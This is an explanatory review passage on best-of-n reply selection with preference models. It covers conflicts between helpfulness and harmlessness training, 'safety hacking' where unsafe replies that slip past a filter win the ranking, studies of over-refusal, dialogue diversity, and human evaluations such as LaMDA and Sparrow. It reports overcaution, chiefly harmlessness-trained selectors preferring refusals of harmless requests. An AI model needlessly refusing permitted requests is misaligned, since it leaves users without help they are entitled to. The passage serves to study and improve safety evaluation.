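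The table shows some of the average results. In each test the preference model chooses between two replies, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous: prefers the answer | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| Unsafe requests from the same test set: prefers the refusal | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Dangerous requests from another test set: prefers the refusal | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |
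| Ordinary instructions: prefers the better reply | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| Instructions with an attractive but wrong reply: prefers the correct one | 23% | 65% | 22% |

The top two rows come from XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution. A harmless request in this style might be "How do I kill a process on my computer?" The harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal for 94% of such requests, while models trained on both kinds of comparison preferred it for 36%.

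The last row is more surprising, because the harmlessness-only models did best on a test of helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a preference model more resistant to replies that only look helpful. But these models preferred the worse reply to ordinary instructions 82% of the time, so they may simply score eager or elaborate replies lower, and therefore happen to pick the better reply when the eager one is wrong.

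#### What this could do to best-of-16

These results are for pairs, but we can estimate what such a preference model might do when choosing among 16 candidates. Suppose the base model needlessly refuses a harmless request in 5% of its drafts, and answers an unsafe request in 5%. For simplicity, suppose also that for any one message, the preference model ranks all the refusals above all the answers or the other way round, as often as the XSTest results suggest. The unwanted kind of reply is among the 16 candidates 56% of the time. If it is there and the preference model favours it, the user sees it:

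| Preference model | Needless refusals shown | Unsafe answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5% | 5% |
| Helpfulness only | 5% | 50% |
| Harmlessness only | 53% | 1% |
| Both | 20% | 8% |

In this example, selecting with the mixed model quadruples needless refusals and slightly increases unsafe answers, even though the model ranks most pairs correctly. Real scores overlap more, and a larger preference model should make fewer mistakes, so these results are not predictions for a current chatbot.

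#### Evidence of interference

Tanwar and Atanasova argue that helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other during joint training. One of their measures is retention, the share of test items the mixed model got right among those that at least one single-aim model got right. Retention averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

This measure probably exaggerates the interference. The single-aim models often disagree, and when there are only two replies, one of the models must be right. So the mixed model would have to be nearly perfect to retain every correct choice made by either one.

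Adding the harmlessness data barely reduced accuracy on the 17 helpfulness tasks, where the mixed models averaged about 50% and the helpfulness-only models about 51%. The difference was larger on the eight harmlessness tasks, where the mixed models averaged 61%, compared with about 71% for the harmlessness-only models. The loss was largest on requests that plainly called for a refusal, such as the dangerous requests in the third row of the first table.

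A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for each input. The researchers identified the neurons with the highest average activations on the helpfulness data and those with the highest on the harmlessness data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers.

They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models. Switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

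Shared neurons could be a sign of cooperation if both aims need the same information. To test this, the researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons from each single-aim model into the mixed model and checked whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction. Scores range from −1 (never) to +1 (always). On harmlessness tasks the score was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the two aims seem to pull the same neurons in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, which is close to no pattern.

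Interference may be less of a problem in the larger preference models that companies use. Bai and colleagues found that giving harmlessness more weight in training reduced a large model's accuracy in judging helpfulness much less than a small one's. Tanwar and Atanasova tested only small models and left larger ones to future work.

### Safety hacking

Separate models for safety and helpfulness avoid this interference. Usually, a safety filter removes the replies it judges unsafe and a second model ranks the rest, as in LaMDA. But in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show that drafting more candidates can make the user more likely to see an unsafe reply, which they call safety hacking. This happens when the filter lets through a few unsafe replies and the ranking model gives them high scores.

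#### The theorem

The user sees an unsafe reply whenever the best unsafe candidate that passed the filter outscores the best safe one. To find how likely this is, pick any score level. Let a be the chance that a single draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above that level. Let b be the chance that a draft is unsafe, also passes and also scores above it. If at least one unsafe candidate clears the level and no safe one does, the unsafe reply is certain to win. With n candidates this happens with probability

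(1 − a)^n − (1 − a − b)^n

The true risk is at least this large for any level we pick. Swapping safe and unsafe in the same argument gives an upper limit.

In the paper's example, 1% of drafts are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe draft, so a is 0 and b is 0.01. The chance of showing an unsafe reply is at least 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. With 16 candidates it is 15%, the same as for the made-up statistic that appeared in 1% of drafts, but here the faulty drafts have passed a safety check.

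The result changes if some safe replies score just as highly. Suppose 1% of drafts are safe replies that pass the filter and exceed the level, and another 1% are unsafe replies that do so. With 100 candidates, the theorem then only bounds the risk between 23% and 77%. The risk depends on which kind of reply is more common at the very top of the scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that if unsafe replies increasingly dominate there, the risk approaches 100% as n grows.

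This can happen even when both models are very accurate on average. If the filter wrongly passes one draft in 1,000 and the ranking model overrates only those drafts, both models have small average errors. Yet with about 3,000 candidates, the system would show an unsafe reply 95% of the time.

In a simulation, drafting more candidates made the system either much safer or much more dangerous, depending on the ranking model's errors. Of all drafts, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The safe replies were better on average, but the ranking model's errors were five times as widely spread for the unsafe ones. When the system drafted a single reply, 2.3% of those that passed were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, the reply shown was unsafe 99.96% of the time. When the errors were equally spread for safe and unsafe replies, the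 rate fell to zero by 32 candidates.

#### The test with real models

Wachi and colleagues then collected 714 hostile prompts from three public test sets and drafted 256 replies to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Alibaba. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, removed any replies that it rated less than 95% likely to be safe, and a preference model called Beaver ranked the rest. A separate classifier from the HarmBench test set classified the chosen reply as safe or unsafe.

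The researchers repeated the ranking on the same candidates with another preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The percentages below exclude cases where no candidate passed the filter.

| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies shown, n = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe replies shown, n = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| – because no safe candidate passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| – because an unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

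With one candidate there is nothing to rank, so the 9.1% reflects only the filter's mistakes. Drafting more candidates fixed most of those cases, because by n = 256 there was nearly always a safe reply to choose. Beaver still often selected an unsafe one, more than twice as often as Skywork.

The difference must come from the ranking, since everything else was the same. Among the candidates that passed the filter, Beaver gave very high scores to a larger share of the unsafe replies than of the safe ones, while Skywork did the reverse. Wachi and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ. It may be because Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project, which trains its helpfulness model separately from its model of harm. A model that scores only helpfulness could easily give its highest score to a reply that fully complies with a dangerous request. Developers who rely on the filter for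 safety may choose such a model on purpose, because it seems to let them filter for safety and rank for helpfulness separately.

A second safety filter, Google's ShieldGemma, gave a similar but weaker result. With Beaver ranking the candidates, unsafe replies rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, not a large change given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The causes of unsafe replies changed much more clearly. Cases with no safe candidate fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while cases where an unsafe candidate beat a safe one rose from zero to 13.8%.

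These figures depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes. If it tends to label detailed replies as unsafe, and Beaver tends to give detailed replies higher scores, the experiment would exaggerate the problem. The researchers say they don't treat the classifier as ground truth. They also had GPT-5-mini score the chosen replies for safety and usefulness together, and with Beaver those scores got worse as n grew.

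#### Why the remedy is only partial

To reduce safety hacking, the paper proposes choosing less aggressively among the replies that pass the filter. The method first limits all scores to a fixed range, so that no extreme score counts for too much. It then applies the rule of Huang and colleagues, which picks a reply at random, with better odds for replies that score further above a cutoff.

The setting β controls how cautious the selection is. It can make a reply at most 1 + (score range / β) times as likely as picking at random from all the replies that passed. With a score range of 4 and β = 1, the limit is a factor of 5, however many candidates the system drafts. In the simulation, this limit kept unsafe replies between 1.5% and 2.4% for every number of candidates. When the researchers cut β to 0.02, the unsafe rate at 8,192 candidates rose to 15%.

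The method chooses among replies that pass the filter and cannot detect which of them are unsafe. If 9% of the passing replies to a message are unsafe, choosing among them at random shows an unsafe one 9% of the time. The guarantee can also be loose. If the replies shown are, on average, twice as likely as they would be under random choice, the theorem allows the share of unsafe replies to rise from 9% to as much as 38%.

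Caution can even make the system less safe. With Skywork and 256 candidates, the cautious method showed unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for always choosing the top-scoring reply. Skywork mostly ranked safe replies higher, and the cautious method made less use of that ranking. A developer therefore needs to know which way the preference model errs before deciding how far to trust it. Improving the filter helps in either case, because fewer unsafe replies then reach the ranking.

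### From hostile prompts to ordinary conversation

Hostile prompts are an efficient way to find rare failures. Tests with them show that selection can undo some of the benefit of a safety filter, and that the choice of ranking model matters. But when every prompt asks for something harmful, a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so the test cannot detect needless refusals.

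The rates don't carry over to ordinary use either. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 10 are hostile and 500 are harmless but sound sensitive. If selection raises the rate of unsafe replies to the hostile messages from 9.1% to 13.4%, fewer than one extra user gets an unsafe reply on average. If it also raises the rate of needless refusals of the sensitive ones from 5% to 20%, as in the earlier example, 75 more users get no answer. One unsafe reply could still do more harm than 75 refusals, depending on what it says, so a developer needs both numbers to compare the harms.

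None of these experiments counted needless refusals before and after selection. Tanwar and Atanasova's XSTest results come closest, but they come from choices between prepared pairs, not from replies that a chatbot drafted and showed. Research on refusals has mostly tried other ways of reducing them.

*RISA* (2026) tests a method that inspects a drafted reply and decides whether it needs changing, using harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. Three models initially refused about 4%, 26% and 54% of 200 such prompts, and the method correctly intervened in 50%, 42% and 79% of those refusals, respectively. Raising the threshold for refusing reduced needless refusals slightly but weakened protection against harmful prompts. The wide range among the models suggests that the effect of selection will depend heavily on the base model. If a model refuses a harmless request in 54% of its drafts,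 16 candidates will almost always include an answer, and a good preference model could remove most of the refusals.

Another approach is to score refusals directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that, on harmless prompts, averages a score from the same Skywork model with GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the reply is a refusal. GPT-5-mini's instructions include a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer, through a partial refusal that offers a useful alternative, to a reply that scolds the user and refuses even safe requests. A developer could add a score like this to the best-of-n ranking and use the same scale to compare the drafts with the selected replies. The developer would need to check the ratings against people's judgements, because Chittepu and colleagues found that an automated judge's ratings of helpfulness and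 harmlessness mostly rose and fell together.

The best human evidence that selection can improve safety without making a chatbot evasive comes from DeepMind's Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, paid raters compared replies to ordinary questions and also tried to make the chatbot break its rules. A chatbot that stayed safe by refusing to answer would have lost the comparisons on ordinary questions. Choosing among eight candidate replies consistently raised the rate at which raters preferred the result, whether the base model had been prompted, fine-tuned on good examples or trained by reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement learning with selection gave the best results on both tests, and the finished system broke the rule that raters were targeting in 8% of conversations.

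But those questions were mostly factual, and the researchers had removed toxic content from the half that came from a public dataset. The questions therefore probably included few of the sensitive but harmless messages that a chatbot is most likely to evade. Sparrow also did no better than simpler versions at following several of its rules, including those against giving medical or legal advice. The researchers suspected that convincing search results were partly to blame. They also noted that many of the people whose choices trained the preference model had never done the rule-breaking task, so they might have preferred some replies without realising that those replies broke a rule. If someone asked how to stop taking an antidepressant, for example, the preference model may have favoured the medical advice that the rule was meant to prevent.

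## Human-judged tests in open-domain conversation

Most of the ordinary questions in Sparrow's tests had factual answers. In open-domain conversation, people chat about anything without a set task, and many replies can suit the same remark. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, tested selection in this kind of chat and asked people which replies they preferred. They also tested replies picked at random from the same candidates, which partly separates the effect of selecting a reply from the effect of drafting several.

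### Drafting five different replies

In ordinary best-of-n, the base model drafts each candidate independently. Lee and colleagues used a chain of prompts instead:

1. The first prompt gives the model the conversation so far and asks for a reply.
2. The second prompt includes that reply and asks for another that differs in both wording and meaning.
3. Three more prompts do the same, each listing all the replies so far.
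4. A preference model scores the five candidates, and the chatbot shows the one with the highest score.

Each prompt also contains three worked examples. The researchers chose examples with varied replies.

In one test conversation, a customer orders French dressing for a salad and learns that there is none. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, wrote five independent drafts of the customer's reply, and in all of them the customer took the regular dressing. With chained prompts, the customer asked for ranch in one draft, asked what else was available in others, and settled for "French or Italian" in another, even though there was no French.

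Five native English speakers counted how many of the five replies in each set had different meanings. For TinyLlama, the average was 1.9 with independent drafts and 3.7 with chained prompts. For Llama2-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, it rose from 2.3 to 4.6. They also counted how many replies fitted the conversation, which with chained prompts was about 4.0 out of five for TinyLlama and 4.9 for Llama2-7b. The selector therefore had more bad replies to avoid with the smaller model.

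Chained prompts are slow because each one needs the previous reply. A single prompt that asked TinyLlama for all five replies at once produced 3.4 different meanings, almost as many as chaining did. Lee and colleagues say that their method lets small models rival large ones with less computing. This is true of TinyLlama, but five drafts from a 13-billion-parameter model take about as much computing as one draft of the same length from a 70-billion-parameter model, before counting the longer prompts and the scoring.

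### Training the selector

To train the selector, the researchers took 500 conversations of three to six turns from DailyDialog, a dataset published in 2017. Five different language models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama2-70b, each wrote a one-sentence reply to every conversation. The researchers checked the replies by hand and edited any that didn't make sense. In one conversation, a speaker starts to say where a couple could go on their honeymoon, and the guesses in the five replies are the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. The dataset, called o2mDial, also has 100 test conversations, which the researchers used to measure how varied the candidates were.

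Annotators compared every pair of replies to the same conversation and chose the reply they would prefer from a conversation partner. Each conversation had five replies, which make ten pairs, so the training set contains 5,000 pairs. The researchers used these choices to fine-tune a preference model from the open-source project OpenAssistant.

They also trained a second version on only the half of the data that the original model had handled worst, which were pairs where it had scored the reply annotators rejected higher or scored the two similarly. This version did better on nearly every measure, and the results below for selected replies come from it.

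### What each stage contributes

Lee and colleagues measured variety with Distinct, which divides the number of different words in a collection of replies by the total number of words. Suppose a chatbot answers three messages with "I love tea", "I love jazz" and "I love tea". The replies contain nine words, four of them different, so Distinct-1 is 0.44. Distinct-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. The replies contain six pairs, three of them different, so Distinct-2 is 0.50.

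Distinct has some drawbacks. A string of random words would score very well, and scores fall as a collection grows because common words recur. It also measures diversity across the whole collection, so a chatbot could score well while giving every user the same reply to a particular message.

The researchers therefore measured coherence too. For the entailment score, a language model classifies whether the reply follows from each earlier turn, contradicts it or does neither. For UniEval, another model outputs yes or no for whether the reply is coherent given the conversation, and the score is the share of yes outputs.

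These are the results on DailyDialog test conversations:

| Model and measure | Plain model | Random pick of five | Selected from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, Distinct-1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| TinyLlama, Distinct-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| TinyLlama, entailment | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| TinyLlama, UniEval | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama2-13b, Distinct-1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Llama2-13b, Distinct-2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
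| Llama2-13b, entailment | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama2-13b, UniEval | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For TinyLlama, a random pick accounts for 0.24 of the 0.28 rise in Distinct-2, or 86%, so most of that gain comes from drafting different replies. The gain in Distinct-1 is split about evenly between drafting replies and choosing one. For Llama2-13b, the random pick accounts for 63% of the gain in Distinct-2 but only a quarter of the gain in Distinct-1.

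Coherence depends much more on selection. Asking the larger model, Llama2-13b, for different replies increased variety but lowered its UniEval coherence score from 0.85 to 0.80, presumably because some of the more unusual replies didn't fit the conversation. Selecting among the replies then raised the score to 0.87.

How much each stage contributes also varies by dataset. In the same test on EmpatheticDialogs, a 2019 collection of conversations about emotional events, TinyLlama's Distinct-2 score rose from 0.61 for the plain model to 0.70 for a random pick and 0.82 for the selected reply, so selection contributed more than half of the gain. None of the selector's training conversations came from EmpatheticDialogs, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the style of DailyDialog.

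Picking at random from five independent drafts would be the same as drafting once, so the random pick's improvement over the plain model must come from the prompts, which ask for different replies and include varied examples. The plain model saw only the conversation. A single draft written with the same examples might have achieved some of the gain with a fifth of the computation, but the study didn't include that comparison.

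The paper's abstract describes an improvement in response quality of up to 90%. TinyLlama's Distinct-1 score rose by a similar amount, 94% (from 0.16 to 0.31), but Distinct-1 measures the variety of words. TinyLlama's UniEval score on the same conversations rose by only 12%.

### What the judges preferred

Five native English speakers compared the selected replies with the alternatives. They read a conversation with two possible next replies and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to. Each judge saw 60 conversations for each comparison, half from DailyDialog and half from EmpatheticDialogs.

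The table shows the percentage of wins, ties and losses for the selected reply:

| Selected reply against | TinyLlama | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 85 / 9 / 6 | 74 / 18 / 8 | 50 / 33 / 17 |
| Random pick of five | 76 / 16 / 18 | 58 / 25 / 17 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Choice of the original OpenAssistant model | 57 / 20 / 23 | 47 / 27 / 23 | 42 / 30 / 28 |
| Llama2-70b | 30 / 35 / 35 | 32 / 41 / 27 | 38 / 39 / 23 |
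| GPT-3.5-turbo | 26 / 44 / 30 | 28 / 48 / 24 | 37 / 40 / 23 |

Two entries contain errors, since TinyLlama's percentages against a random pick add up to 110 and Llama2-7b's against the original OpenAssistant model add up to 97. Even if TinyLlama's extra 10 points were wrongly counted as wins, the selected reply still won 66% of the comparisons and lost 18%.

The judges clearly preferred selected replies to random ones for all three models. The true preference is probably stronger than the table shows, because about one in five random picks should be the selected reply itself, and those comparisons can only end in a tie.

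No one compared the random pick directly with the plain model, but we can estimate how much of the judges' preference came from selection. If we count each tie as half a win, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the win rates into score gaps. For Llama2-13b, the selected reply is 0.69 points ahead of the plain model's and 0.53 ahead of a random pick, so selection accounts for about three-quarters of the lead. The share is a little over half for Llama2-7b and about half or more for TinyLlama, depending on which of its figures is wrong. Most of TinyLlama's gain in Distinct-2 came from drafting different replies, but selection seems to have mattered to the judges at least as much as drafting did.

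Fine-tuning the selector on conversations also helped. Without it, the replies that the OpenAssistant model chose from TinyLlama's candidates on DailyDialog scored 0.73 on Distinct-2 and 0.77 on UniEval, almost the same as random picks. A general preference model may therefore add little to casual chat unless it is trained on that kind of conversation.

#### How far the results go

The margins shrink as the base model gets larger. Selected replies won 85% of comparisons with plain TinyLlama but 50% with plain Llama2-13b. A larger model makes fewer mistakes for the selector to avoid. Gao and colleagues also found that a stronger base model gained less from selection. All three models are far weaker than current chatbots, so the 85% figure is a poor estimate of how much selection would add today.

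The small panel also makes the narrower results uncertain. For Llama2-13b, the fine-tuned selector beat the original OpenAssistant model by 42% to 28%. If all 300 judgements were independent, the margin of error on that 14-point lead would be about 9 points. If the five judges all saw the same 60 conversations and always agreed, it would be about 21 points, and the lead could be due to chance. TinyLlama's 79-point lead over its plain version is too large to be due to chance in either case. But five people can't represent the tastes of a chatbot's users, even if they judge many more conversations.

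TinyLlama with selection came close to GPT-3.5-turbo, and Llama2-13b with selection beat it. But the larger models wrote one reply each, without worked examples, and the task was to write a sentence of small talk. In the salad conversation, GPT-3.5-turbo replied, "I'll have the Italian dressing then, thank you," which a small model can easily match. The result doesn't mean that a small model with a selector could explain a contract or fix a program as well as a large one.

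### Whether preference meant helpful or harmless

Lee and colleagues argue that human preference includes helpfulness and harmlessness, which they call critical to a chatbot's real-world utility. Their experiment can't support that claim because the annotators and judges chose the reply or chatbot they would prefer to talk with, and no one rated helpfulness or harm. The judges also read conversations from existing datasets instead of bringing their own problems to the chatbot.

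The researchers noticed that the selected replies often encouraged further conversation by adding information or asking the other person a question. That is a reasonable goal for a chat partner, but it is closer to engagement than to helpfulness. For example, when someone describes a frightening symptom, a sympathetic question may keep the conversation going when the person needs to see a doctor.

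Any preference for harmless replies would mostly have to come from the original OpenAssistant model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced the original RewardBench, tested that model. Both papers identify it as version 2 of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large preference model, so they used the same release. In each safety test, the model had to score the appropriate reply above an inappropriate one:

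| Safety test | Appropriate reply | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 100 | 82.0% |
| Requests for offensive content | Refusal | 100 | 99.0% |
| Unsafe requests from XSTest | Refusal | 154 | 76.6% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Answer | 250 | 83.2% |
| Do-Not-Answer questions | Refusal | 136 | 40.4% |

The model's overall safety score was 75.1%, compared with 92.2% for the best model in the study and 50% for random guessing. It was good at rejecting offensive text and usually recognised harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. But on Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a language model should refuse, it chose the harmful reply more than half the time.

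Its other results suggest it often judged replies by appearance. It chose the better reply in 83.2% of ordinary chat pairs but only 22.8% of pairs in a harder section, where many of the wrong replies looked good but answered a slightly different question. In one ordinary chat test, where the better and worse replies had the same average length, it chose correctly only 41.1% of the time. If fine-tuning left some of this preference for length in place, the selector may have favoured longer replies, and the judges may have liked those replies partly for their length.

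These scores don't measure how safe the fine-tuned selector is. Its new training data consisted of small talk, which does little to preserve what a model has learned about refusing dangerous requests. The better version was also trained only on pairs that the original model had handled badly, which could move it further from its earlier behaviour. But fine-tuning on so few conversations might leave its safety judgements largely intact. Running the selector on RewardBench's 740 safety pairs would test this with little compute.

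### LaMDA's human ratings

Google's tests of LaMDA in 2022 involved much more human rating, and the raters judged quality and safety separately. Thoppilan and colleagues compared a pre-trained model of 137 billion parameters with a version fine-tuned for quality and safety. Both chose among several candidates, but only the second ranked them by predicted crowdworker ratings. Crowdworkers then judged the replies shown:

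| Rating | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |

The first three rows come from 1,477 conversations of up to three turns. The safety ratings come from 1,458 turns of conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad replies. The share of unsafe replies fell from 12% to 5.4%, while quality on ordinary messages improved. Evasive replies to everything could not have produced both results, because vague replies don't count as specific. But the ordinary and provocative messages were separate sets, so the chatbot could still have been evasive on harmless questions about sensitive topics.

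Crowdworkers could rate a reply specific only if they found it sensible, and interesting only if they also found it specific. The share of specific replies rated interesting barely changed, from 32% before fine-tuning to 30% afterwards. The fine-tuned chatbot produced more interesting replies only because more of its replies were specific.

The second version's training on filtered conversations may also explain some of these gains. A random pick from the fine-tuned model's candidates would have shown how much selection contributed, as it did in the study by Lee and colleagues, but the LaMDA results don't include one.

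LaMDA's developers also tested helpfulness directly. Crowdworkers talked to chatbots that either played Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain or recommended music. Other crowdworkers looked up the facts and then rated the replies. They judged 65% of the finished system's Everest replies helpful, compared with 18% for the pre-trained model. The figures for music were 57% and 31%.

This is a much better measure of usefulness than asking who would make a pleasant conversation partner, although the test covered only 600 turns. The test is even weaker evidence about selection, because the finished LaMDA could look up facts and the pre-trained model couldn't. About 30% of the finished Everest chatbot's replies gave facts that the crowdworkers couldn't trace to a known source, and a rater who didn't check might well have found those replies helpful.

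Thoppilan and colleagues report that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among LaMDA's raters and that the safety objectives reflected US society. The researchers did not study patterns of disagreement among the raters. The approach to safety also missed harms that develop slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot.

### Replacing people with models, and single replies with conversations

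Many recent experiments use models instead of human judges. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, tests selection among eight replies to each of 1,000 messages from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two existing preference models judged the choices, so the researchers could repeat the experiment with 50 random splits of the training data, which would have been very expensive with human judges.

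Repetition reduces random error but not a judge's biases. If a judge and a selector both score long replies higher, every repetition will favour long replies. One of the two judges was INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, whose rank varied widely in the cultural tests by Zhang and colleagues.

A reply can also be good on its own but tiresome as part of a pattern. Lee and colleagues tested only the next reply, and the earlier turns came from their datasets, so the chatbot never had to continue a conversation it had shaped itself. A selector that tends to choose questions might end every turn with one. The first question could seem friendly, but by the tenth the user could feel interrogated. Judges who see one reply at a time would not notice this repetition.

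*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) used a design that could reveal such a pattern. At each turn, judges compared a human-written reply with one from a language model, and the researchers plotted how the preference changed over the conversation. They also used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, running it 50 times on each pair at a high temperature to imitate the variation among people. They checked its preferences against human ones before using it on further scenarios. The study did not test selection, but the same method could compare selected replies with random picks over a whole conversation.

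## Measurements of response diversity

To find out whether a chatbot gives different users the same answer, such as Luna for a cat's name, researchers have to send it the same message many times and compare the replies. Individual users can't see this repetition, although they can notice habits within their own conversations, such as a question at the end of every turn. A change that helps each user can still make the results more uniform overall. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

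### Ways to measure repeat diversity

One way to measure diversity is to compare the meanings of replies. A language model such as Sentence-BERT converts each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which we can picture as an arrow. Replies with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of replies, so identical replies score 0 and replies whose arrows are at right angles score 1.

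The average distance between pairs of replies can mislead, because it can be the same for sets with different numbers of distinct recommendations. Suppose two replies recommend Paris and two recommend Tokyo, and the vectors for the two cities are at right angles. Two of the six pairs have a cosine distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.67. Four different recommendations, each with a cosine similarity of 1/3 to the others, also have an average distance of 0.67.

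*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the determinant of the table of similarities, which is the squared volume of the shape the arrows span. The determinant is 0 for Paris and Tokyo, because a repeated reply adds no new direction, and 0.59 for the four different cities. When the researchers rewarded average distance while training a model to recommend cities, two cities dominated its recommendations. Rewarding the determinant produced the most varied recommendations of the versions they compared.

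*NoveltyBench* (2025) measures diversity by counting how many answers different in meaning a chatbot gives when it replies ten times to the same prompt. A classifier groups the replies that amount to the same answer. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the prompts include 100 written for the test and 1,000 from real users. Two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave only about two different answers in ten tries.

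The benchmark also has a utility score, which combines variety with quality:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × u_i

The sum includes only replies that differ from all the earlier ones. k is the number of replies, u_i is the quality of reply i from 1 to 10, and p = 0.8 represents the user's patience in reading on. A chatbot that gives the same 9-point reply ten times scores 2.0, while one that gives four different 7-point replies and then repeats itself scores 4.6.

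Entropy, used earlier for the rainy-afternoon suggestions, can also measure the diversity of replies once each reply has a category. A small sample understates entropy because 16 replies can't cover more than 16 categories.

Diversity is harder to measure in long replies. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between models that answered general instructions, and suspected that their measures work better on single sentences. They therefore focused on summaries of Reddit posts, which are much shorter than many chatbot answers.

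Measuring diversity under best-of-n also requires many more drafts. Sixteen replies to each of 500 messages take 8,000 drafts under ordinary sampling but 128,000 under best-of-16. Researchers can reduce this number by scoring one large pool of drafts per message and calculating how often best-of-n would choose each one. A draft that outscores a share u of the pool gets a weight of about n × u^(n−1), the multiplier derived earlier. At n = 16, a pool of 256 drafts gives about as much information as 31 shown replies, whereas dividing it into separate groups would give only 16. The same pool gives estimates for every smaller n.

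### How corpus diversity can hide repetition

Measuring one reply to each of many messages takes much less computation, but it can give the opposite result. Suppose users ask for a cat's name, a dinner idea or a film. For each request, the base model says "It depends on your taste" in 40% of its drafts and makes each of three specific suggestions in 20%. The preference model always ranks the three suggestions in the same order, all above the stock phrase.

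| | Single draft | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that replies to two different requests differ | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance that two replies to the same request differ | 72% | 5% |

Choosing the reply with the highest preference score removes stock phrases, so replies to different requests have less in common. It also makes replies to the same request less varied, so nearly everyone who asks for a film recommendation gets the same film.

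Kirk and colleagues' results contain a real case of the same blindness, although it comes from training. They started with a model fine-tuned on example summaries, then either selected among its drafts or trained it further by reinforcement learning. These are the scores for the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Fine-tuned model | After reinforcement learning | Best-of-64 |
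|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat diversity, word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| Repeat diversity, meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
| Corpus diversity, word sequences | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Corpus diversity, meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the variety in replies to the same post, but the corpus scores did not change. We can therefore infer very little from best-of-64's nearly unchanged corpus scores about how much its replies to the same post vary.

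### Direct measurements of best-of-n

Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 with LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The selected replies had corpus diversity similar to or higher than the fine-tuned model's, both in word sequences and in meaning. The study's main results for repeat diversity compare only the fine-tuned model and the one trained by reinforcement learning, so they don't show the effect of selection.

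Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared best-of-16 with several training methods, all based on the same LLaMA model, and measured diversity over 16 replies to each prompt. The methods had similar overall diversity scores, but the part of the score based on Sentence-BERT differed more clearly between them.

The overall score averages measures of wording, meaning and whether one reply logically implies another. If one measure barely changes with the method, the average understates the effect. A related test of logical relations showed no meaningful difference between Kirk and colleagues' LLaMA models, although it showed less repeat diversity after reinforcement learning in their OPT models. Similar overall scores are therefore weak evidence that selection preserves variety. Both studies also fixed n for each model when measuring diversity,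 so they do not show how quickly variety falls as a system drafts more candidates.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) measured vocabulary under best-of-2 using the type-token ratio, another name for Distinct-1. The models added a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets software recognise machine-written text. Under two kinds of watermark, selection raised the ratio by 3.0% and 3.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it by 3.7% and 5.7% for Phi-3-mini.

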